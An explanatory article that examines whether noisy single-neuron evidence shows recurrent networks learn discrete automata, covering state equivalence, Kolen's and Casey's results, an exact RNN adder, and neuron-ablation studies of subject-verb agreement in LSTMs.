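# Whether noisy neuron-level results can show that recurrent networks learn discrete structures

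## Recurrent networks, finite automata and the inference in question

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each symbol to the next. A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but it carries forward only its current state, which is one of a finite list of separate states. Researchers who look inside trained recurrent networks often find a neuron whose value roughly follows something a simple machine would keep track of, such as whether a quotation is open or how many brackets remain to be closed. Many have concluded that the network has learned the machine's rule. The match is usually imperfect, and it often changes when they retrain the network from a different random start. Whether the conclusion follows depends on its exact meaning and on several assumptions that researchers cannot check by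 plotting one neuron.

### How a recurrent network works

Two functions describe any recurrent network:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), x(t)), output = g(h(t+1))

Here x(t) is the input symbol at step t, h(t) is the hidden state before that symbol arrives, and h(t+1) is the hidden state after it. Training fits both the update function f and the function g that turns a hidden state into an output. Because f is the same at every step, a network trained on strings of ten symbols can also run on strings of ten thousand, though its answers may be wrong. The network cannot go back to earlier symbols, so h must already contain whatever it will need later. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, contrast this with the transformer, the design behind most current language models, which can look at the whole input again at each step. When they trained both on only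 the final answer, recurrent networks needed orders of magnitude fewer examples than transformers to learn to add numbers modulo m.

Three designs are common in the literature. The simple or Elman network takes a weighted sum of the old hidden state and the input, then applies tanh to keep each entry between −1 and 1, so that h(t+1) = tanh(Wx(t) + Uh(t) + b). A gated recurrent unit (GRU) adds gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step. They set how much of each entry to keep and how much to overwrite. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries a second vector, the memory cell. The network uses its gates to add to or subtract from that vector, so the vector's entries can grow well past 1. For an LSTM, "hidden state" means both vectors.

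A neuron, which many papers call a "unit" or "cell", is one coordinate of the hidden state. A seed is the random number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data in one training run. A probe is a separate classifier trained to read a chosen variable from the hidden state.

Transformers have replaced purely recurrent networks in most language work, but some models still use recurrence. In *M²RNN*, Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe production language models that alternate recurrent layers with attention, the transformer's mechanism for looking back at earlier text. These recurrent layers are mostly linear, which makes them fast to train but, in the common versions, limits the kinds of state they can track. Swapping a single non-linear layer into an existing model of this kind improved its accuracy.

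### The parity machine and the counter machine

A finite automaton has a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state. A fixed rule determines the next state from the current state and the input symbol, and each state has an output. The standard small example reads a string of 0s and 1s and outputs whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

| Current state | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Output |
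|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd | 0 |
| Odd | Odd | Even | 1 |

On the string 1011, the machine moves from Even to Odd, stays there, returns to Even and ends in Odd, which is correct because the string has three 1s. The machine keeps no record of its input except its current state. It is in Even after reading 11, 0000 or a million symbols of which half are 1s, so its later behavior cannot depend on which of those strings it read. Two histories lead to the same state if every possible continuation gives the same outputs after both. This condition is also the formal test for a discrete state inside a network.

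Parity needs two states however long the string is, but for other tasks no finite number of states is enough. To recognise the strings aⁿbⁿ (some number of a's followed by the same number of b's), a machine must keep track of how many a's it has read, and that number has no upper limit. A counter machine is a finite automaton with one or more whole-number counters attached. In the general version that Merrill (2020) describes in *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata*, each symbol can add to a counter, subtract from it or reset it, and the machine can check whether a counter is zero when choosing its next state. On aabb the counter runs 1, 2, 1, 0 and the machine accepts, while on aaba the final a sends it into a rejecting state.

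Recurrent networks differ in a similar way to the two machines. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, showed that an LSTM can hold a counter in a single coordinate of its memory cell. A GRU or a tanh Elman network cannot count without limit in this way, because its values stay between −1 and 1 and a computer stores them with finite precision.

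### Why the comparison began

Recurrent networks and finite automata both compute the next state from the current state and the current symbol. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) even treats a recurrent network as an automaton with infinitely many states. Describing a network as a finite automaton is also appealing in practice, because nobody can read a rule off a matrix of weights, whereas the table above specifies what the parity machine will do on every string.

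The experimental work started with Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*. They trained an Elman network with three hidden neurons to predict the next letter in strings from a small artificial grammar, which they drew as a diagram of nodes joined by letters. The network classified 70,000 random strings as grammatical or ungrammatical without an error. Only 0.3 per cent were grammatical, so they also tested it on 20,000 grammatical strings, and it accepted them all. It also predicted correctly in strings of more than 100 letters, though no training string was longer than 30. When they grouped the hidden states by similarity, the groups matched the nodes of the grammar. But they found that a network with more neurons than the task required could pass the same tests without forming such clear groups.

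In the 1990s researchers began to build automata out of these groups, a procedure now called automaton extraction. In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) explicitly called it a hypothesis that the clusters correspond to the states of an automaton the network has learned. According to the summary in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026), Casey proved in 1996 that a recurrent network that robustly models a regular language (a set of strings that some finite automaton can recognise) must organise its hidden states to correspond with that automaton. The proof assumes robust behaviour, which a plot of one neuron does not establish.

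Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) popularized plots of single neurons as evidence in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*. They trained LSTMs on *War and Peace* and the Linux kernel's source code, and found one neuron that switched on inside quotation marks and another whose activation decayed steadily from the start of a line to its end.

### The five premises

The step from such a plot to a rule is easy to take. Of an LSTM that they had trained on aⁿbⁿ, Weiss and colleagues wrote, beside a plot of its memory cell, that it "has clearly learned to use an explicit counting mechanism". In a footnote they added that the counter was imprecise and accumulated small deviations. Their case did not rest on the plot alone, since they also tested strings longer than those in training. An argument that did rest on the plot would need five premises:

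1. Some neurons track a variable that the rule uses.
2. The imperfect match is measurement noise and not the sign of a different code.
3. The variable takes separate values and changes as the rule says, also on inputs longer than those in training.
4. The network's output depends on the variable.
5. Other training runs give the same result.

Premise 1, the observation itself, usually has the best support. Karpathy and colleagues picked their examples from their best networks. These examples are enough to show that such neurons exist, but they are weak evidence of how closely a typical neuron follows anything. Two years later, *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) noted that definite, quantitative conclusions are hard to draw from individual cells, and that inspecting cells individually becomes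 less useful as the hidden state gets larger.

After training, an ordinary recurrent network has no randomness in it, so the same string always produces the same hidden state. If a neuron sits near 0.9 after most strings with an odd number of 1s but at 0.3 after some of them, something about those strings causes the difference. The measurement "noise" in premise 2 can therefore only mean a fault in how the researcher reads the variable. For instance, the researcher might watch one neuron when the variable lies along a subspace, a set of directions in the hidden state that need not line up with single neurons. The alternative is that the network stores something else, which often agrees with parity.

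In 1989, Cleeremans and colleagues found that the hidden states within each group were further divided by the path that had led to the node, which a finite automaton would not retain. In another experiment they capped the strings at eight letters, so that the legal next letter could depend on position. A network with 15 hidden neurons learned to use small differences of this kind to distinguish the sixth position from the seventh. On a plot those differences would have looked like scatter around the true state, but the network's predictions depended on them.

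Accuracy on a set of short strings isn't enough to establish Premise 3, because a network can get them all right without a reusable rule. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, extracted an automaton from a network at successive points while it learned parity. At first the automaton grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for each training string. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge until a finite automaton was left, and the network generalised only then. Networks trained on short strings sometimes stayed accurate on strings up to length 10,000. A network could also learn something in between, a graded variable that works partly like a symbol but becomes less reliable as its value changes. For example, a counter may be right for small counts and drift on large ones.

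A neuron can satisfy the first three premises and still have no effect on the network's output. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a representation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. They add that a probe's high accuracy shows that the information is present, but not whether the network relies on it. Premise 4 therefore calls for an experiment, usually an interchange intervention, in which the researcher replaces part of the hidden state on one input with its value from another and checks whether the output changes as the rule predicts.

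Two runs can give "the same result" in premise 5 even if the parity neuron is in position 12 after one and position 40 after the other, because, as van Rossem and Saxe note, reordering the neurons doesn't change the algorithm. Other differences between runs do count, such as differences in accuracy on longer strings. Goo, Yun and Jung (2026), in *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, trained a recurrent model with short-range attention to keep a running total modulo 5, on strings of up to 40 symbols. On strings of 80 symbols, its accuracy averaged 69 per cent over seven seeds, where guessing would score 20 per cent. The standard deviation was 22 percentage points, so one run of that model would be a poor guide to the accuracy of the next.

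### Three conclusions of different strength

"The network has learned the rule" can mean at least three things, and the premises they need are not the same.

The weakest is the behavioural claim that the network behaves like the rule, which concerns only its outputs. It needs only the part of premise 3 that can be observed from outside, which is that the network answers as it would if the variable followed the rule, on long inputs as well as short ones. Testing this does not require finding a neuron, and finding one does not help much. When Weiss and colleagues plotted their LSTM's activations on a string of 1,000 a's and 1,000 b's, the counting was clearly visible, but the network misclassified the string.

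A stronger, internal claim is that this network contains the rule's states. It needs premises 2, 3 and 4 in full but only a looser form of premise 1, since the variable could be spread over a subspace instead of held in a single neuron. It does not need premise 5, because one network can contain the states of the parity machine even if no other run produces them. Good behaviour is not straightforward evidence for the claim. The larger networks of Cleeremans and colleagues passed the tests even though their hidden states did not group clearly by node, while Casey proved that robust behaviour requires a correspondence with the automaton. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a network may keep a good deal of extra information about the path and still have hidden states that divide into an Even region and an Odd region. A researcher looking for tight clusters would miss that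 correspondence. Whether the internal claim is true therefore depends largely on what counts as containing a state.

The general claim, that networks trained this way learn the rule, is the one researchers most often want to make and the hardest to support. It needs all five premises, with the evidence for 2, 3 and 4 gathered on a fair sample of runs and not only on the run that gave the best plot. It must also specify the design, task and training procedure, because the answer can change with any of them. In *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026), an ordinary recurrent network had the same parity accuracy at length 64 on all five seeds. One of the new models in the same comparison reached 100 per cent on one seed and stayed near 73 per cent on the other four. Someone who had trained only the successful seed could have made a sound internal claim about that network but would have been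 wrong about the model in general.

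## What it means for a continuous network to have discrete states

Judging whether a network contains a rule's states requires a definition of a state that works when memory can take any value between −1 and 1. The definition of state equivalence used for automata applies unchanged. Two histories are equivalent exactly when they give the same outputs under every continuation. This definition depends only on outputs, so it applies to a vector of real numbers as well as to a table, and the distance between two hidden states doesn't affect whether they are equivalent.

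### State equivalence in a single neuron

Suppose a network with one neuron must store whether a quotation is open. The input x is 1 for an opening mark, −1 for a closing mark and 0 for anything else. The neuron's activation h follows the update h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + 3x(t)), and the network outputs "open" when h is positive and "closed" when it is negative.

Because tanh keeps the sign of its argument, any positive h stays positive after an ordinary character or an opening mark. It becomes negative after a closing mark, because 2h − 3 is at most −1. Likewise, any negative h stays negative after an ordinary character or a closing mark and becomes positive after an opening mark. The neuron therefore has exactly two states, on strings of any length. Grouping its values by distance would misidentify these states, because 0.1 and 0.96 belong to the same state, while 0.01 and −0.01 belong to different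 states.

The same reasoning works for larger networks. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a textbook section on discrete-time recurrent neural networks, lists the conditions under which such a network behaves as a given automaton. Each automaton state must have its own region of hidden-state space. The regions must not overlap, but they need not cover the whole space. The starting hidden state must lie in the starting state's region. Whenever the automaton moves from state q to state r on some symbol, the network's update on that symbol must map every point in q's region into r's region. The output must also be correct at every point in each region. A network that meets these conditions is correct on every string because it starts in the right region and each step takes it to the right next region.

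The regions need not have a recognizable shape on a plot. In *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, Blair and Pollack (1995) trained two-neuron networks on seven small artificial languages and looked for states using a procedure based on state equivalence. They divided the hidden states each network could reach into those it accepted and those it rejected. They then split any part in which the same symbol took some points to one part and other points to another, and repeated this. If the splitting stops, the remaining parts are the states of an automaton that matches the network exactly. A computer can only do this on a grid, so they compared the results from 200 × 200 and 500 × 500 grids. They regarded this as strong evidence, but not proof.

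One network's hidden states had no obvious clusters, yet on the finer grid the procedure ended with a seven-state automaton. Another network had learned all its training strings, but its largest automaton grew from 341 states on the coarse grid to 881 on the fine one, which suggests that no finite automaton matches it. In a third, a single pass through the training data moved the weights by a total of only 0.004. The analysis produced automata of up to 2,564 states before that pass, but stopped at four states after it. The network had already learned its training set by then, so its training accuracy did not show when it became a finite-state machine.

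### Clusters in untrained networks

Clusters can also appear in untrained networks. In *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, Kolen (1994) gave a two-neuron network random weights and, without training it, ran it on every string of up to eight letters from the artificial grammar that Cleeremans and colleagues had used in 1989. The hidden states formed clusters, and strings in the same cluster shared their last two letters. In that grammar the last two letters determine the current node, so each cluster corresponded to a single node.

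Each letter applies a fixed function to the hidden state. In common recurrent networks these functions usually shrink the space, so two hidden states move closer together when they are updated with the same letter. If each letter halved the distance, the hidden states for two histories that shared their last five letters would end up 32 times closer than they were before those letters. Hidden states therefore form clumps according to the latest letter, and smaller clumps within those according to the letter before it. Kolen concluded that training mostly adjusts the output function to correctly label clumps that the network would have had anyway.

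This considerably weakens the 1989 plots as evidence of learning, but it does not show that the trained network lacked the grammar's states. If the clumps satisfy the conditions on regions and the output function labels them correctly, the network has those states by the definition above, even if training did little or nothing to create them.

Parity is harder for a network that only shrinks distances between hidden states. The strings 1000000 and 0000000 share their last six symbols, but the first has an odd number of 1s and the second an even number. Shrinking would bring their hidden states together, and after a long enough run of 0s no output function could reliably tell them apart. A network that still distinguishes odd from even after long shared endings has a memory that Kolen's mechanism cannot explain. Researchers who want to use clusters as evidence of a learned state should therefore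 choose a task in which recent symbols do not reveal the state.

### Kolen's objections to extracted states

A year earlier, Kolen's *Fool's Gold* had criticized the practice of treating each group of nearby hidden states as a single state. The paper starts from state equivalence and gives two ways such groups can violate it.

The first example is a tanh network with three neurons and no input. It outputs A when the first neuron is below zero and B otherwise. Kolen started it from a thousand points inside a ball of radius 0.01, which any clustering method would put in one group. After one step the points were still close together and all gave B. At the seventh step they lay on both sides of the output boundary for the first time, so some gave A and others B. By the fiftieth they had spread over the whole set of hidden states that the network visits in the long run. The greatest distance between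 any two points grew exponentially until the size of that set limited it.

All thousand points receive the same future input, which is no input at all, but their outputs still come to differ, so by the definition they are different states. If a researcher merged them, the merged "state" would sometimes lead to one successor and sometimes to another, and the network would look random even though its update is deterministic. Using smaller groups only delays the problem. If distances double at each step, groups a thousand times smaller delay it by about ten steps. Kolen adds that telling a random machine with few states from a deterministic machine with many is very hard, and probably intractable.

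Kolen's other example involves no neural network. A point moves round a circle at constant speed, and an observer notes at regular intervals whether it is on the left (l) or the right (r). The record alternates between runs of r's and runs of l's. Because each half of the circle takes the same time, the two runs in any turn differ in length by at most one. Records from points moving at many different speeds form a language of strings like rⁿlⁿ, where n has no upper limit. This is essentially the aⁿbⁿ pattern, which no finite automaton can recognise. It is a context-free language, one class up in the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the machinery they require.

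If the observer instead divides the circle into three regions, l, c and r, the points move exactly as before, but the record has the form rⁿcⁿlⁿ, again give or take one symbol per run. That language is context-sensitive but not context-free, which puts it in a still higher class. The computation appears more complex because the observer drew one more line. Kolen concluded that the researcher's choices determine whether a continuous system counts as a finite automaton.

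### Casey's theorem

Casey's theorem in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* (1996) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It proves that a robust network must organise its hidden states like the smallest deterministic automaton that can do the same computation.

According to *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets* (Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues, 2000), a continuous network has the states of an automaton only if its space of hidden states contains a separate closed set for each one. Each set must have a non-empty interior, which means that it contains at least a small ball and not just isolated points or a thin line. Each set can be defined as all the points from which the network gives the same outputs as the automaton does from the corresponding state. The sets are then equivalence classes of hidden states, and a single class can consist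 of several scattered pieces.

"Robustly" here means that the network gives the right answer on every string, however long, even when noise moves its hidden state at each step by any amount up to some fixed distance. Maass and Orponen pointed out in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* (1996) that this requires perfect reliability, and explained how the proof depends on it. If noise can move the network to a given point while it reads a string, the network must still answer correctly on every continuation from that point. Two strings that require different answers after the same continuation therefore cannot lead to the same point. Since noise can move the hidden state to any point within the permitted distance, all points in a ball around each hidden state must belong to the same discrete state.

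The proof also assumes that a finite automaton can do the task. Casey had added a corollary that removed this assumption, stating that networks with noise of this kind can recognise only regular languages. Maass and Orponen found a mistake in the argument for the corollary. Casey had assumed that a closed and bounded space can hold only finitely many separate sets with non-empty interiors, but infinitely many separate intervals fit between 0 and 1, such as those from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on. Maass and Orponen supplied their own proof, which also covers networks whose answers are only probably right. Casey (1998), in *Correction to Proof*, repaired the corollary and restated the theorem in a more general form, and the result about how hidden states are arranged still holds.

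The upper limit on the noise also matters. Maass and Orponen showed that a recurrent network can recognise any regular language without error if the noise stays below some limit, which depends on the language. Maass and Sontag proved in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that with Gaussian noise, where a disturbance of any size has some small probability, no recurrent network can reliably recognise even the strings that begin with 0. The network loses a little of its memory at each step, so for long enough strings only the last few symbols can affect the answer. Rounding error in a digital computer does have a limit, so Casey's condition is reasonable for the networks in this literature, though it would be less so for analog hardware or a brain.

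### Whether robustness answers Kolen

Casey proved that if a network is perfectly reliable under noise, its hidden states for different automaton states cannot overlap. They do overlap in Kolen's three-neuron network, but that network is not perfectly reliable under noise, since a shift of 0.01 is enough to change its output by the seventh step. Casey's theorem therefore does not apply to it, and the two results are compatible.

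Divergence alone does not prevent a network from having discrete states. If several chaotic neurons were added to the quotation network but not connected to the output or the first neuron, nearby hidden states would diverge. The network would still have exactly two states, because the divergence would never change an output. The problem in Kolen's example is that points cross the output boundary.

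The rotating point example applies less to trained networks than it appears to, because training fixes the output function, and state equivalence then determines the regions, so an observer can't redraw them. The same hidden states could make up a different machine if the output function were different, as they should, because the output is part of the computation. The two language classes in the example also come from a family of points moving at different speeds, whereas one point at one speed produces at most three kinds of turn with two regions and at most seven with three. Kolen's objection still holds against anyone who decides by eye how many clusters a plot contains.

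Casey's condition is hard to verify in practice because it concerns every string and every permitted disturbance, which no finite test can cover. Reviewing a decade of experiments, Carrasco and colleagues reported that networks trained on finite-state tasks typically behaved like automata on strings about as long as those in training. On longer strings, the clusters began to blur and eventually merged, and the outputs became wrong. Those networks had never been robust in Casey's sense, however well separated their clusters looked at first. The theorem therefore does not justify reading states off a plot unless someone has shown that errors do not build up in that particular network.

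### Scatter and drift

Whether errors build up is separate from how large they are. Between quotation marks, the quotation neuron's update is just h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)). If the neuron starts at 0.1, it moves to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, and settles at about 0.96. If it starts at any negative value, it settles at about −0.96. The slope of the update at these resting points is 2(1 − 0.9575²), or about 0.17, so each step shrinks a small error near these points about sixfold.

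An integrator neuron, by contrast, adds its input to its old value. With no input, its update is h(t+1) = h(t), so it can hold any number but also keeps any error it picks up. The table shows both neurons after a single error of 0.01 and under independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 at every step.

| | tanh(2h) | Integrator |
|---|---|---|
| A single error of 0.01, one step later | 0.0017 | 0.01 |
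| The same error, two steps later | 0.0003 | 0.01 |
| Typical error after 100 noisy steps | about 0.1 | about 1.0 |

The integrator's figure is 0.1 × √100 = 1, because the typical total of independent errors grows as the square root of their number. In a trained network, the disturbances come from other neurons and are not really random. If they all had the same sign, the integrator would drift by 10 rather than 1 after 100 steps.

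The tanh neuron can withstand even errors of that kind, so this small memory is robust in Casey's sense. Once h is above 0.44, its next value before any disturbance is at least tanh(0.88), or about 0.71. A disturbance of up to 0.26 at every step therefore leaves h above 0.44, even if it always pushes h down.

A plot of the readings can make a discrete memory look graded, or the reverse. The tanh neuron with errors of 0.1 gives readings scattered around 0.96, which a reader might take for a graded signal, though the underlying memory is discrete and stable. The integrator, counting brackets with errors of only 0.001 per step, is typically off by 0.01 after 100 steps, so its readings sit almost exactly on the whole numbers. After a million steps it is off by about one bracket. Its memory was graded all along, but the first 100 steps were too few for the errors to build up visibly. The amount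 of scatter therefore cannot justify Premise 2, which treats an imperfect match as measurement noise. A more informative test is to disturb the hidden state and see whether the disturbance fades.

### An adder that is provably exact

Both the regions and the scatter appear in a network that performs a useful task, adding binary numbers. *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs* (Anselmi, 2026) proves that a tanh network with two neurons can do this without error for numbers of any length. The network reads the two numbers from the right, one pair of bits at a time. At each step it must add the carry to S, the number of 1s in the pair, and output the sum modulo 2. It only has to remember the new carry, which is 1 if the sum is 2 or more and 0 otherwise.

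Anselmi trained the network on all 256 sums of two numbers of up to four bits, using an unusual loss function that penalised it for giving the correct bit a probability below 90 per cent or above 98 per cent. The loss fell to zero after 8,717 passes through the data. The trained networks then made no mistakes on any sum of numbers up to 14 bits, or on long random sequences. Anselmi then simplified one set of weights by hand, and the proof concerns this simplified network. The network's next step depends on the hidden state only through one number, Z = −0.4h₁ − 0.25h₂. When Z is between −0.058 and 0.015 the carry is 0, and when it is between 0.21 and 0.283 the carry is 1. The proof works out where each possible input sends each interval.

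| Carry before | S | Range of Z after the step | Carry after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.0115 to 0.0061 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.0487 to −0.0380 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.2150 to 0.2760 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.0510 to −0.0351 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2262 to 0.2766 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2164 to 0.2443 | 1 |

Every range lies inside the correct interval by a margin of at least about 0.005, and the output bit is also correct in all six cases. No input sequence can therefore move Z out of the two intervals, and the carry stays correct even with an error of nearly 0.005 in Z at each step, which is far more than rounding produces. Slightly different weights would also work, so training doesn't have to find exact values.

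The network adds 3 (011) and 1 (001) from right to left, starting with Z = 0. The rightmost bits are both 1, so S = 2, Z rises to 0.27 and the output is 0. The next pair has S = 1, Z stays at 0.27 and the output is 0. The last pair has S = 0, Z drops to −0.04 and the output is 1. The outputs, read from last to first, are 100, which is binary for 4.

This precision would be hard to see in a plot of one neuron. With Anselmi's weights, the first neuron's value is between −0.64 and −0.39 when the carry is 0, and between −0.25 and 0.08 when it is 1. The spread within each state is wider than the gap between them. All of that spread comes from the inputs, since the neuron's value also depends on which bits have just arrived. Anselmi divides the hidden states further by the output bit the network has just produced, which makes four regions. But regions with the same carry lead to the same outputs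 for any later inputs, so two states are enough to predict those outputs.

Anselmi also gives an exact three-neuron adder that has two states by the definition but is not robust, which shows what Casey's condition adds to state equivalence. The sign of the first neuron stores the carry, and when S = 1 the neuron's update is h(t+1) = tanh(h(t)). This update never changes the sign, so in ideal arithmetic the carry is never lost. But the value shrinks towards zero and is only about 0.01 after 10,000 such steps, so an error of any fixed size would flip the sign if the run of such inputs were long enough.

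The result is limited evidence about trained networks in general, because the proof covers weights that had been cleaned up by hand and the training relied on a rarely used loss function. Anselmi conjectures that every discrete task has stable exact solutions that training can reach. Maass and Orponen had already shown that noise-tolerant solutions exist for regular languages, but whether ordinary training finds them must still be checked for each network.

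### Random switching without discrete states

Conversely, a network can look discrete from the outside without being discrete inside. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to imitate hidden Markov models, which jump between a few discrete states with fixed probabilities and emit symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state. The networks received random Gaussian numbers as input at every step and learned to produce symbol sequences with the same statistics as the models'. This worked for chains of two to five states, a ring of four states, and three states with jumps between every pair.

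When Torre and colleagues switched off the noise in such a network, the hidden state settled at the same point from every start. Noise was therefore not knocking it between separate resting points, one for each state, as happens in the tanh neuron with occasional large disturbances. With the noise on, the hidden state travelled round closed loops. Each loop had slow regions, where the hidden state lingered and one symbol was the most likely output, and fast stretches that carried it almost deterministically to the next slow region. More noise made the loops larger.

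A single resting point does not by itself show that a network lacks discrete states. Anselmi's adder also ends up in one place if it reads only 0s, because adding zeros clears the carry, yet it has two states. Whether a network has discrete states depends on how it behaves under all its inputs. In a hidden Markov model, the chance of leaving a state at the next step is the same however long the model has been there. In these networks, that chance depended on where in the slow stretch the hidden state was. Torre and colleagues measured the average number of steps before the most likely output changed. It was more than eight deep in a slow region, and between two and eight in a zone just downstream, where the most likely output was still the same. Two hidden states that favour the same symbol can therefore have different futures, so they are not equivalent even when compared only by the probabilities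 of what comes next.

The match with the model's states also got worse as the chains got longer. Networks that imitated chains of three, four or five states did not develop extra slow regions. They reproduced the finer differences in output through the angle at which the output function reads the loop, so counting slow regions would have given the wrong number of states even when a network's output statistics were correct.

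In the same networks, some neurons controlled the switching between slow regions. The network trained on a two-state model had two groups of three such neurons, and each group switched on at the start of a move in one direction. When Torre and colleagues silenced a group, the hidden state stayed trapped in its current region, and when they doubled the group's activity, the hidden state overshot the next region. It would be wrong to conclude from this control that the network's memory consists of two discrete states.

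## What a neuron that tracks a variable shows

Premise 1 is that some neurons track a variable that the rule uses. One of the most detailed tests of this in a network trained on ordinary text used subject-verb agreement. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb must be plural because "boys" is plural, even though the nearer noun, "car", is singular. A network that follows the agreement rule has to store the subject's number, singular or plural, until it reaches the verb.

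### Two number neurons in a language model

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked for this variable in an LSTM that other researchers had trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. It had two layers of 650 neurons each and no special training on agreement. They generated test sentences from short word lists, 600 for each combination of structure and number. The network scored a point when it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Lakretz and colleagues then repeated the tests while ablating each of the 1,300 neurons in turn, which means fixing its activation at zero.

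Neurons 776 and 988 had far larger effects than any others. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50. A dash means accuracy dropped by less than 10 points.

| Test sentence | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
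| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| Sentences from a natural corpus | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Neuron 776 mattered only for plural subjects and neuron 988 only for singular ones. The gates explain how they hold the number. At each word, an LSTM updates a memory cell C as follows:

C(t) = f(t) × C(t−1) + i(t) × (new value)

The forget gate f sets how much of the old value stays, and the input gate i sets how much of the new value enters. Neuron 988's input gate opens at a singular subject, which stores the subject's grammatical number in the cell. Over the next few words, the input gate is close to 0 and the forget gate is close to 1, so "near the cars" hardly changes the stored value. Neuron 776 does the same for plural subjects. Both neurons' output weights favour one verb form over the other.

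The gates must change at the right words, so Lakretz and colleagues also looked for neurons that follow sentence structure. They trained a regression to predict the number of open phrases at each word from the activity of all the neurons. It explained 85 per cent of the variance on sentences it had not been fitted to. The activity of neuron 1150, which had one of the largest weights in the regression, rose steadily between subject and verb and dropped sharply afterwards, even when another verb came in between. Its connections to the forget gates of neurons 776 and 988 were strongly positive and those to their input gates were strongly negative, between 7 and 16 standard deviations from the average. When neuron 1150 is active, it therefore pushes both number neurons towards keeping their stored values.

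The evidence for neuron 1150 is weaker than for the number neurons. On sentences with a second noun, removing the structure-tracking neurons as a group generally did more damage than removing random groups of the same size. But removing 1150 alone had no effect comparable to removing 776 or 988. Its weights show that it can control the gates, but other neurons evidently do enough of this for the network to work without it.

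### How far removal goes beyond correlation

Removing a neuron can show that the network's answers on these sentences depend on it, which a correlation cannot. Removing neuron 776 lowered accuracy by 44 percentage points. Chance can't plausibly explain a drop that large, because the random error with 600 sentences is about two points. The size of the drop also depended on whether the subject was singular or plural, which a general disruption of the network would not explain.

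This does not yet show that the network follows the agreement rule. The network also had a cruder method, storing the number of the latest noun, which gives the right verb whenever no other noun comes between subject and verb. With 776 and 988 left out, a probe could still read the subject's number from the remaining neurons for a few words, but after the second noun it read that noun's number instead. Lakretz and colleagues found ten neurons that individually behaved like this. They also found that 776 and 988 almost always held the correct number even when the network chose the wrong verb, so a neuron can follow the rule when the network's output does not. The cruder method may have interfered in those cases.

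If removing a neuron has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use it. Removing any one of the ten neurons didn't hurt accuracy on the simplest sentences, but removing all ten did. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false findings in this kind of research, treats such redundancy as a general problem for ablation, because one pathway can compensate for the loss of another.

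A large effect from removing a neuron does not show what the neuron does, either. In *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*, Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025) trained an LSTM to repeat words sound by sound. Removing neuron 49 raised the error rate to as much as 80 per cent on both real and invented words. When they examined the errors, they found that the damaged network was stopping too early, which the error rate alone could not have distinguished from a failure to store the sounds.

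Fixing a neuron at zero also doesn't test the change the rule describes. If neuron 776 simply held the rule's variable, changing its value from plural to singular should make the network consistently choose singular verbs, and accuracy on plural subjects would fall towards 0. With the neuron fixed at zero, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that the network lost the number rather than switched it. Testing for a switch requires giving the neuron the value it takes in another sentence, as an interchange intervention does.

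The gates also leave premise 3 open. With f = 1 and i = 0, the cell's update is C(t) = C(t−1), the same as the integrator's, so the cell keeps any error it picks up. The two number neurons inhibit each other, which could help keep the signal clear, but Lakretz and colleagues did not disturb the cells to see whether they would recover.

### Twenty more networks and a failure on nested sentences

The 2019 study analysed one network in detail. A footnote reported that the key findings also held with other seeds and settings, but gave no figures. The follow-up, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020), gave figures for Italian. The researchers took an existing LSTM and trained 19 more that differed from it only in their starting weights. In 19 of the 20, the most important neuron held the subject's number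 in the same way as in the 2019 study. In seven of those 19, a single neuron stored both values, positive for plural and negative for singular.

For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, removing at most three neurons reduced every network's accuracy to chance. As the researchers removed more, up to ten, average accuracy fell to about 10 per cent, so the networks were choosing the singular verb nearly every time. Grammatical gender, which Italian adjectives must match, depended on a similarly small number of neurons.

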